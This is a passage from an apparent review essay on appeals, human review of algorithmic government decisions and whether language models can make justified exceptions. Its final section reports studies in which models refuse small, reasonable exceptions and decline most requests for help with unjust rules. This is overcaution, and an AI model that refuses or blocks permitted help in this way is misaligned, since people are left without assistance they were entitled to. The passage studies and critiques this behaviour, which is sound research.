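These proposals become harder to apply when an official makes the final decision. Huang and Grote assume full automation for this reason. An official may misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one, so finding a fault in the program does not settle whether the decision was wrong. The cleaner could run the program 50 times with different incomes, but she could not test the official this way, so she would need to know what he saw on the screen and what reasons he recorded at the time. The formal definitions are also less useful, because officials rarely state a probability or a threshold.

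Stewart would require an explanation even when a score is only advice. If an irrelevant change moves the score a lot, either the score influenced the official and the agency must defend it, or it had no influence and the agency should explain why it uses the program at all. The agency might instead use scores only to decide which files to open first, but the score still determines who gets checked, and people may want to contest that.

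In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) also argue that rights to contest should cover programs that merely support a decision. They imagine a loan officer who may lend only to people with a credit score above 580. If an applicant scores exactly 580, the officer signs the refusal, but the score determined the outcome.

### Building systems that people can challenge

Landau and her co-authors made 17 recommendations after a January 2024 workshop with American officials, researchers, advocates and technology companies. One participant with severe disabilities described how hard it was to challenge decisions by Idaho's Medicaid (public health insurance) agency after it automated its assessment of people's needs, according to *Challenging the Machine*, the organisers' summary in Lawfare.

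Their main recommendation is that agencies plan for challenges while they are still deciding whether to automate. An agency should announce its plans publicly, consult the people they would affect and choose a technique those people can understand. Before launch it should test the appeal process on realistic cases, and it should keep a way to abandon the system if people prove unable to challenge it. Letters should tell people what they must show to win. Contracts should stop suppliers from using trade secrets to block a challenge, and the staff who hear appeals should be trained in how automated systems go wrong.

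The agency must also be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, so it has to keep old versions of the program and records of each case. This is fairly easy with a program of fixed rules but harder with a large language model that runs on a company's computers, because the model's answers can vary and the company may withdraw the version that decided the case. An agency that uses such a model should settle in the contract how it will reproduce past decisions.

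Another recommendation is that when a statute grants care on grounds of "medical necessity", the agency must not treat the factors in its program as the only way to prove it. Claimants should be able to present other relevant facts to the person who hears the appeal. This would help people whose problems the form doesn't cover, and it comes close to what defenders of exceptions want.

Landau and colleagues wanted binding federal standards that built on an executive order by President Biden, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. They also report that key AI developers did not attend the workshop despite repeated invitations, so the recommendations had less input from the companies that would have to build such systems.

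### Repairing errors nobody has reported

Suppose the cleaner wins, and the agency turns out to have confused 400 applicants with someone of the same name. If one in twenty of them appeals, appeals will correct 20 cases. An authority could instead have a duty to look for its own errors and correct them without waiting for a claim. After each successful appeal, it would work out what went wrong, search its files for the same cause, decide those cases again and pay what it owes. If the files left doubt about a case, it would write to the person and ask.

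Britain's pensions department has done something like this for mistakes made largely by people. In January 2021 it began searching its records for pensioners it had underpaid. That year the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported that the department owed an estimated 134,000 people more than £1 billion, and that some of the errors went back to 1985. The rules were complicated, and staff had missed manual steps. Many of these pensioners had little chance of noticing, since they did not know what they should have received.

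Such a search finds only errors that leave a trace in the files, so it would miss the father who could not report his income because he was in hospital. It may also find people who were overpaid, and claimants would soon fear it if the agency demanded that money back. An agency could reasonably pay everything it owes and waive most overpayments caused by its mistakes. Agencies have little financial reason to look for people they owe, so an auditor or ombudsman should be able to order a search.

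### Feeding appeals back into the rules

Correcting 400 files does limited good if the program keeps confusing people who share a name. Landau and her co-authors suggest that agencies monitor how often people challenge decisions and why, because a high rate may mean the system should be redesigned or shut down. A low rate is harder to interpret, since people may be satisfied or may have given up.

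Abiri (2026) offers a more detailed plan in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, which examines what would lead people to accept that AI systems have rightful authority over them. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed. Reviewers would have to respond to every substantial point. The authority would periodically review recurring problems, and people could petition it to change a rule. In the cleaner's case, the register might show several successful appeals about shared names. The agency would then have to match dates of birth as well, or explain publicly why it would not.

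Abiri warns that appeals can become theatre when reviewers cannot see the full record, when the organisation under review decides what they may look at, or when their rulings change nothing. If an agency learns only from appeals, its rules will gradually come to fit the kind of people who appeal, so it should combine the register with random checks of cases nobody disputed.

### Who has to do the work

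Critics object that a right to contest gives the work to the person already harmed. The cleaner did nothing wrong, yet she has to understand the letter, find her payslips and perhaps miss a shift. Landau and her co-authors acknowledge that people on low incomes often cannot pay a lawyer and that free legal services have little capacity. A right to submit 50 altered files would demand even more of her. Stewart concedes that trained testers, not people looking for a home, usually carry out the tests that expose housing discrimination in the United States.

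The best reply is to take most of the work off the claimant. Under Stewart's plan, she would only have to ask for a test. Standard checks would then run automatically, and she would receive a plain-language report, with publicly funded experts available for difficult cases. Once she shows a reason for doubt, the agency should have to prove that its decision was right, and stop collecting the money until it does. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems. With such a right, a tenants' association could challenge how the agency matches names on behalf of everyone affected.

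This answers much of the objection, but no agency or association can supply facts that only the claimant knows. The right to contest can correct errors that depend on those facts only if claimants are willing to use it.

### Harsh rules correctly applied

A right to contest also does little for someone when a harsh rule is applied to her as intended. Suppose a Dutch parent in 2013 has every right described so far, but has paid only half of her own share of the childcare costs. She inspects her file and finds no mistake. She tests the program and learns that she would have kept her allowance if she had paid in full, and that changing her name or nationality makes no difference. She sends in proof of what she paid, which confirms that she did not pay the rest. Under the highest court's reading of the law at the time, the decision is correct and she must repay the whole allowance.

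Freiesleben and his co-authors deliberately leave such complaints aside, because they ask only whether a decision meets the decision-maker's own standards. Some of Stewart's cases show the same limit. Stewart reports that the plaintiffs in six cases against online platforms had full access to evidence but lost because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. That was not the reason in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs' allegations did not show that the companies had aided a terrorist attack. But those plaintiffs also lost on the law, and testing the software would not have helped them.

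Defenders of a right to contest can reply that people may challenge an agency's reading of the law as well as its facts. The Dutch court changed its reading in 2019, though years too late for many parents. People can also challenge how a rule was made. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld an order that stopped the state from using a new algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care, because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. Abiri's petitions might get a harsh rule changed, though perhaps only for later claimants.

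None of this helps the parent if the law is clear, parliament adopted it properly and nobody is willing to change it. She then needs a reviewer who may depart from the rule because the result is unreasonably harsh. Defenders of exceptions disagree here with those who want only a right to contest, since a reviewer who can only check whether an official applied the rule correctly would have to confirm her debt. But an official's power to make exceptions does little to help the parent if she cannot challenge a refusal to use it. A hardship clause should therefore come with a duty to give reasons and an appeal to someone who can apply the clause afresh.

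## Whether human reviewers correct machine decisions

Besides allowing appeals, most governments promise that an official will check a machine's output, or at least be able to change it. Michigan's experience suggests that such a check can miss many errors. When the state reviewed the fraud accusations its MiDAS system had made with no human involvement, 85 percent were false. The state also reviewed 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part, and Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that 44 percent of those accusations were false. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But even if human involvement halved the error rate, about 10,000 of the accusations in which staff played a part were still false.

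### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on the role of people in automated government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, a term whose legal definition is still disputed. Green thinks all three approaches share the untested assumption that people can check machine decisions.

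Green argues that human reviewers mostly can't correct machine decisions. An agency usually adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one. In the research Green reviews, people often reject accurate advice and accept bad advice. Explaining the advice does not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust a wrong recommendation more.

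Green also objects that the promise of human review makes bad systems look safe. Austria's employment service said its program for rating jobseekers was objective and precise. When critics pointed to the program's limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would check. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the Loomis case, allowing judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green finds this contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless and a score that does change one has the effect the court feared. That goes a little too far, since a judge could let a score tip a close case and ignore it in others. But the court had little evidence that judges can limit a score's influence this way. In experiments with simulated cases, seeing a risk score led judges and law students to give risk more weight relative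 to other considerations.

Green would object to an agency using a system it should never have adopted, even if human reviewers caught every error. If an official corrected every false match by a facial recognition program, police surveillance would become more accurate, but that would not help people who object to the surveillance itself. Checking every sum would not have helped Dutch parents under the all-or-nothing approach either.

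### Accepting what the machine says

Critics of human review mention automation bias more often than any other failure. Green cites a study of London police who were using live facial recognition. Although nobody had ordered them to follow the system, the officers judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment at the University of Washington in which people chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased it was. Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026) reports that participants followed the biased recommendations about 90 percent of the time.

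Practice does not necessarily teach people to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. In an opinion piece for The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people had not learned to do so even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A benefits official may have less chance to learn than they did, because if she approves a wrong refusal and the claimant does not appeal, she never finds out.

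### Following advice that fits a prejudice

People do not always defer to machines. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, published three Dutch experiments in which participants made decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and read that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. Among 605 members of the public, the algorithm's predictions were no more persuasive than the expert's.

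A second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that faces negative stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find the selective adherence that had appeared among the Dutch public. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, that alertness may fade.

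Other Dutch research did find officials using advice selectively, though not along ethnic lines. Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. This habit offers some protection against a faulty system, because officers will not follow advice they already disagree with. It also means a fair system will do little to correct an officer's prejudice.

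The largest of these tests of whether review reduces discrimination is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of real applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose did at sums, or how much that applicant repaid. About a third decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

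Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. People who decided alone slightly favoured women, whereas those advised by the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences.

However, even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, participants in the Commission's experiment chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. In the Washington experiment the qualified candidates were equally good, so agreeing with the AI did not mean choosing a worse one, which may explain why participants followed its advice so much more often. Neither experiment involved public officials, and the applicants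 in the Commission's experiment had only a small payment at stake. But together the experiments suggest that a reviewer can disagree with a machine nearly half the time and still pass on its bias.

### How often officials override, and with what result

Courts provide the best field data, because American judges have used risk scores for years and researchers can check what released defendants went on to do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges who saw the recommendations of a widely used pretrial tool followed them 70 percent of the time. Judges can therefore depart from the tool's recommendations, and they often do.

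When human reviewers override a machine's recommendation, they usually don't improve on it. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release someone, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared bail judges in one large city with the algorithm they were using. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

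The successful judges seem to have known something that was not in the algorithm's data. *Man and machine* reports that training a program on additional information made it better at predicting those judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. Perhaps the other judges had the same facts but misread them, or reacted to something irrelevant.

Judges may do better with a risk score than without one, even if they override it poorly and do worse than the score alone would. The same review cites an analysis of 22 observational studies that associated risk tools with small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending.

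Caseworkers in United States homelessness services are supposed to use official scores when they decide who gets intensive help with housing. *Street-Level AI* (2025) found that the scores only weakly predicted who received this help, and did not predict it at all for families and young people. The paper compared rankings with caseworkers' decisions, so it cannot show whether the people caseworkers chose needed the help more. Disagreement with a tool is useful only if the reviewer is right, though some official guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign that review is genuine.

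Review can easily add more errors than it removes. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors, which is a good result, but she also reverses 40 of the 950 correct decisions, so the total rises to 65. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are correct, and here only 25 of the 65 overrides were. An agency might accept a lower share if most overrides favoured claimants and a wrongful refusal did much more harm than a wrongful payment. The judges who overrode recommendations in order to jail people were erring in the more harmful direction.

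### When the reviewer reads a summary

Officials may now review a language model's summary of a file instead of a score. They cannot tell from the summary what it leaves out.

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots, run between May and December 2024, of a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. Specialists read every summary before any caseworker used it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even then, 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Byline Times (2025) relays a report that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information.

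The specialists removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults themselves. That is the important question now that the tool is in use. In *Asylum*, a written answer to parliament, Home Office minister Norris (2026) announced that the tool had become operational on 27 April 2026 and that the arrangements for evaluating it were still being set out. Norris added that officials must still read all the evidence before they decide a claim.

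That duty is hard to reconcile with the tool's purpose. EIN, a British immigration law information service, reported that the pilot saved an average of 23 minutes per case by speeding up the review of transcripts. An official who reads the whole transcript may still save some time, for instance when finding a passage again while writing the decision. But if most of the saving comes from skipping the transcript, she can't tell what the summary left out. EIN also reported a legal opinion that criticised the ministry for not sharing the tool's output with asylum seekers. They are the people most likely to notice that a summary has omitted an arrest or confused two dates.

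A similar problem arises when a model selects what an official reads. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency and used language models to track families' progress in caseworkers' notes. The models could identify where a case was moving towards or away from its goals, but they missed developments that only someone trained in social work would recognise. Practitioners most wanted help with those developments. Even a careful supervisor would miss them if she read only the notes a model had flagged. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, also argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewers.

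### Too little time or authority

A caseworker who must approve 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even if she takes no breaks. That is enough time to check that the form is complete, but not to ring the claimant. Shorey (2025) found in *AI and Government Workers*, a report for the Roosevelt Institute, that new tools can add to public employees' administrative load and erode an agency's institutional knowledge.

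Some reviewers also face extra work if they disagree with the machine. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a program that advises caseworkers by applying legal rules. According to the public register that lists Avola, the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register does not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and if they depart from the advice they may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff. If only disagreement requires a justification, agreeing is less work, but nobody measured how often this deters caseworkers from disagreeing.

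Planners sometimes assume that reviewers will not have these difficulties. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI system that flags possible mistakes in American food benefits for staff to check before payment. The simulation assumes that staff correct 80 percent of the real errors they review. If such a system flagged 60 of every 100 errors, staff would correct 48 at the assumed rate but only 24 at half that rate.

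### Who gets the blame

When review fails, the reviewer is usually the person closest to the mistake. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system's failure can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how years of automation had left them out of practice.

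Green gives the example of Detroit police, who arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who said that facial recognition had not failed. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the detectives could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to equip the city's police with the system.

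A benefits agency can create the same arrangement without intending to. If a caseworker has two minutes for each of 200 refusals and her name is on all of them, the record shows that a responsible official decided every case, but not who set the time limit.

### Where review has improved decisions

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a risk score when they decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them independent grounds to doubt the score.

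When someone sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, but only if the creditor has filed the required proof. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that checks the documents and cites the passages it relies on. It raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88 to 94 percent, and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25 percent. They made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48 percent fewer about the debtor's address. A reviewer can check an address against the cited page, but has no such source for checking a program's prediction that someone will reoffend.

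In both cases the reviewers had information they could use to test the machine's output. The order in which reviewers see the information and the output also matters. Green reports that people work better with algorithms if they must form a preliminary view before seeing the advice. A caseworker could read the mother's letter and note a preliminary decision before opening the recommendation.

The caseworker also needs time to review the decision and the power to change it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people relied more on automated advice under time pressure, and less when they had to account for their decisions to others. Accountability can backfire if caseworkers have to explain only their disagreements with the machine, as the critics of Avola feared. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the caseworker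 agreed. The Allegheny staff overrode bad scores even though they needed approval, so a modest hurdle does not necessarily prevent correction. But a caseworker whose appraisal suffers each time she disagrees will probably stop disagreeing.

Finally, the agency has to measure whether overrides are right. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A benefits agency could add decisions it knows are wrong to the reviewers' queue, and stop them before they reach a claimant. It should also include correct decisions that look odd, since otherwise it would reward reviewers for overriding everything. It could then tell the reviewers how they did. The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for such feedback, and for guidance on when to override.

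The evidence for these conditions comes from a few quite different settings, so it is weaker than the evidence that ordinary review often fails. An agency that wants to rely on reviewers should therefore test them on its own cases.

### Green's alternative

Green would make that test a condition of using the system. Under his proposal, an agency must first justify the system in writing. Some uses, including police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate they were. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In cases between these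 two, people should decide unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them. The agency would run these experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with its own staff. After launch, it would track overrides.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the published report. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. If something later went wrong, people would ask why the agency's leaders had adopted the system as well as why a caseworker had missed an error.

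Green's scheme would probably have left the monthly calculation of the Dutch childcare allowance to software and the label of "intent or gross negligence" to people. It might also have stopped the risk model, whose indicators the tax service had never tested. But approval by elected politicians is a weak protection against a harsh policy they support. The scheme also makes agencies justify an algorithm with experiments, but doesn't require the same for officials who decide without one, though they can be just as unreliable. Green was writing about algorithms that follow predetermined rules. A language model can take account of a mother's letter, so whether decisions that need discretion must stay with people now needs testing too.

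### What this means for dignity

Defenders of human decision-making might reply that they never claimed it would reduce errors. On the Kantian argument, the mother is owed a person who considers her reasons and can act on them. Binns also thinks individual justice requires human judgement, whether or not it catches a machine's mistakes. Evidence about accuracy cannot refute either view.

Ordinary review rarely gives people the hearing they ask for. A caseworker with two minutes, a summary and a target to meet has not considered a mother's reasons. If she approves the machine's decision, her approval adds nothing the mother could value if she knew how it was given. It may still reassure the public, as Chen and colleagues found, but the mother has not been heard.

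A reviewer with the time and authority to listen can give the mother that hearing, but if most of the reviewer's overrides are wrong, other claimants will get worse decisions. An agency can limit this harm by reserving such reviews for accusations and for cases where a claimant offers facts the system lacked, since a person is most likely to have information the machine does not in those cases.

The reviewer is owed respect too. Kant's principle forbids using anyone merely as a means, and an agency comes close to doing so if it employs her mainly to sign decisions she cannot check and to take the blame when they are wrong.

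## Whether AI systems can make justified exceptions

Giving a language model decisions that need discretion makes sense only if it can tell when a rule should not apply. Researchers have tested this mostly by giving people and models the same cases.

### A dollar over the limit

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) wrote ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a case that falls outside it. In one, a counsellor may give same-day food stamps only to families with a gross income of $150 a month or less, while other families may wait up to 45 days. The family in the office earns $151. The researchers tested the scenarios on 303 Americans in December 2024. Each scenario had six versions, and each participant saw one at random. Of those who saw the $151 family, 79.1 percent would have given them the food stamps that day.

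People's answers depended on how far a case departed from the policy. When a friend had set a limit of $10 for a bag of flour, 92.3 percent would still buy it at $10.01. Most would deliver a pizza a hundredth of a mile outside the delivery area, but 90.6 percent would refuse if the customer lived 15 miles outside it.

Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly refused, no matter how small the breach was. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions. Google's models were the most flexible, but they were still stricter than people in 48 versions.

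The scenarios mix different kinds of exception, and refusing is worse in some than in others. In one, a shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was already torn when it arrived. The policy exists to stop people from returning clothes they have damaged, so refusing this customer does not serve its purpose, and 72.7 percent of people would have accepted the return. In the case of the $151 family, whoever set the limit at $150 must have expected some families to earn a dollar more, so a model that refuses is at least keeping to a deliberate limit. If the counsellor helps them, a family on $152 can ask for the same.

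The participants also had no budget to protect and no supervisor to answer to, and DosSantos DiSorbo and his co-authors acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely than lay people. One comparison with professionals supports this. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), experts granted disability benefits only slightly more often than language models did. More troublingly, neither the experts' decisions nor the models' were related to their own ratings of how well the person could function.

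### Why moral theories failed and human reasons worked

DosSantos DiSorbo and his co-authors first tried telling the models to decide by a moral theory. This changed the models' justifications much more than their decisions. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour at $10.01 under all three theories they tried. It said the friend might be upset when asked to judge by consequences, pointed to the friend's instruction when asked about duty, and cited honesty and trustworthiness when asked about virtue.

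A likely reason is that none of these theories determines how much one cent matters. Someone who judges by consequences can treat the friend's annoyance as trivial or as serious, and naming a theory could not give the models the sense of proportion they lacked. The answers also illustrate what Tasioulas calls fool's gold, because if a model gives the same answer for three unrelated reasons, those reasons probably did not produce it. Asking a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to reason in steps did little better, narrowing the average gap between its refusal rates and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

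Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained some copies of two models on participants' yes-or-no answers and others on the answers with explanations. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Model | Before training | Trained on yes-or-no answers | Trained on explanations | Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios |
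|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 explanations per scenario than from 303 bare answers. An explanation such as "It's only a penny more" shows why someone bought the flour, which a bare "yes" does not, and the same reasoning applies to a pizza customer just outside the delivery area. This may explain how training on one scenario carried over to others. Gemini learned at least as much from the bare answers, so explanations are not always necessary.

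The models had learned to be more lenient where people were, not just to say yes more often. The researchers tested this by comparing the models' answers with people's answers after shuffling the order of the six versions. The models' answers fitted the real order far better than the shuffled ones.

Copying people's refusal rate is still an odd goal for a benefits agency, because a model that reproduced the 79.1 percent exactly would turn away one in five identical families at random. Automation was supposed to remove this kind of noise. An agency can largely avoid it by turning off the randomness in the model's answers. When the researchers did so, their fine-tuned models nearly always gave the same answer to the same case.

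Models can also be too generous. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests how well they check conversations against a written policy. When the policy contained exceptions, they were the main source of error for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its conditions, while missing context that ruled it out. A benefits model might similarly apply a hardship clause for bereaved parents to a letter that mentions a distant cousin's funeral. Models seem reluctant to make exceptions the policy doesn't mention, but too quick to apply those it does. An agency that writes a hardship clause for a model should test it on letters that nearly qualify.

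### Following the law more closely than judges do

In *Silicon Formalism*, the legal scholars Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger was badly hurt in a friend's car, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

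Some judges were told to imagine they sat in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others had to apply South Dakota's standard, which points to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treated this as the state where both people lived. It also varied where the accident happened and whether the driver or the passenger was the more sympathetic character.

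GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52 percent of their decisions. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Older or weaker models did worse, from 92 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on any model.

The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although the designers read the law as requiring it in 46 percent. They avoided it more under the vague South Dakota standard than under the Wyoming rule. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a seriously injured woman full compensation, and that the standard gave them an excuse to avoid the limit.

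Posner and Saran doubt that every departure from the law was an error. South Dakota's standard tells judges to consider where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there, which is a reasonable reading of the standard. If such readings are allowed, the gap between judges and models is smaller than 48 points. Posner and Saran also mention legal realists, who think that judges who bend the law for moral or practical reasons may help it develop and keep it acceptable to the public.

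Later rulings give the judges some support. They took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit because it interfered with the right to a jury trial. The Dutch Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach the same year. A model that always followed the accepted reading would have applied both harsh rules until the courts dropped them. But the judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so some of their departures were probably mistakes, such as confusing which state the passenger lived in.

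GPT-5's perfect score does not show that it could never depart from a harsh rule, because nothing in the case papers allowed the judge to set the limit aside for hardship. If a statute contains a hardship clause, a model that waives a debt under it is following the law. The experiment does suggest that GPT-5 may treat a standard much like a rule, since it read South Dakota's standard the same way every time. Claimants would gain consistency, but a hardship clause applied this way might miss the unusual cases it was written for.

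*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested whether sympathy for a defendant affected decisions in an appeal by an officer convicted of aiding war crimes. In one version the officer regretted the violence and joined a reconciliation commission, and in the other he mocked the tribunal. The study also varied whether an earlier ruling supported upholding the conviction or reversing it. The 31 federal judges who had decided the case were swayed by sympathy and paid little attention to the earlier ruling. GPT-4o and law students did the opposite. When the ruling supported conviction and the officer was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while most judges reversed it.

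Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that the model should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o mentioned the officer's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant to guilt.

GPT-4o was not clearly wrong to act as it did. The sympathetic officer was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the judges may have been responding partly to nationality. Similarly, an official who is moved by a claimant's remorse may also be influenced by something irrelevant, such as an accent.

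None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran give this as one reason for not fine-tuning GPT-4o, since a model could hardly learn from published opinions to weigh something that judges leave out. Benefits agencies would face the same problem. The people in the flour experiment had no reason to hide why they spent the extra cent, but a caseworker who bends a rule may record only the reasons her manager will accept. A model trained on her files would learn those reasons and could miss the others that led to her decision.

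### Requests to get round bad rules

Citizens may also ask a model to help them break a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how models respond when the rule is bad. The study used an AI model to write 1,290 requests from people who wanted to get round a rule. Most requests involved a rule that there was good reason to break, for instance because the authority behind it had no jurisdiction, because it was absurd, or because it applied retroactively. The rest involved fair rules, for comparison. The study sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. All of these except Grok 4 are newer than GPT-5, though developers have since released stronger models.

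The models declined 75.4 percent of the requests about bad rules, either refusing outright or offering sympathy and general information that did not help with the request. When answering required no dangerous knowledge, they still declined 59.6 percent. They helped with only 4.2 percent of the requests to evade fair rules, so they distinguished slightly between the two kinds of request.

Results varied widely by developer. The GPT-5.4 models helped with about 8 to 11 percent of the requests about bad rules, while Grok 4 helped with 58 percent. But Grok 4 also helped people evade fair rules a third of the time, so general permissiveness explains much of its helpfulness.

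In more than half of the refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. The true share is probably lower, because the AI model that classified the answers found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Even so, the models could often describe what was wrong with a rule and still follow it. Similarly, discussing ethics did not change GPT-4o's decision about the flour.

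The 75 percent figure is weaker evidence about public services than it seems. Pattison and his co-authors deliberately left out people who wanted help with a complaint or an appeal, and they counted a model as declining when it sent someone to a lawyer. For many claimants, seeing a lawyer would be better advice than how to get round the rule. Advising someone to break a rule is also different from deciding, with legal authority, that the rule should not apply to them. A model that refuses to give such advice might still make those decisions well. The finding matters most where no lawful route exists, or where the person would be harmed before an appeal could succeed.

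### Choosing between homeless households

An exception for one person sometimes means that another goes without, as when a caseworker gives the last place in supported housing to a family lower on the list. *Street-Level AI* (August 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on such choices in St. Louis. Each model decided which household in each of ten pairs should get intensive help. The models' choices varied in much the same way as those of lay people in an earlier experiment.

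When given only a forecast of how likely each household was to become homeless again, seven of the eight models tended to favour the household with the better prospects. American homelessness services usually put the most vulnerable first, but the models' instructions did not mention this policy. If an agency does not state its priorities, a model may therefore apply different ones.

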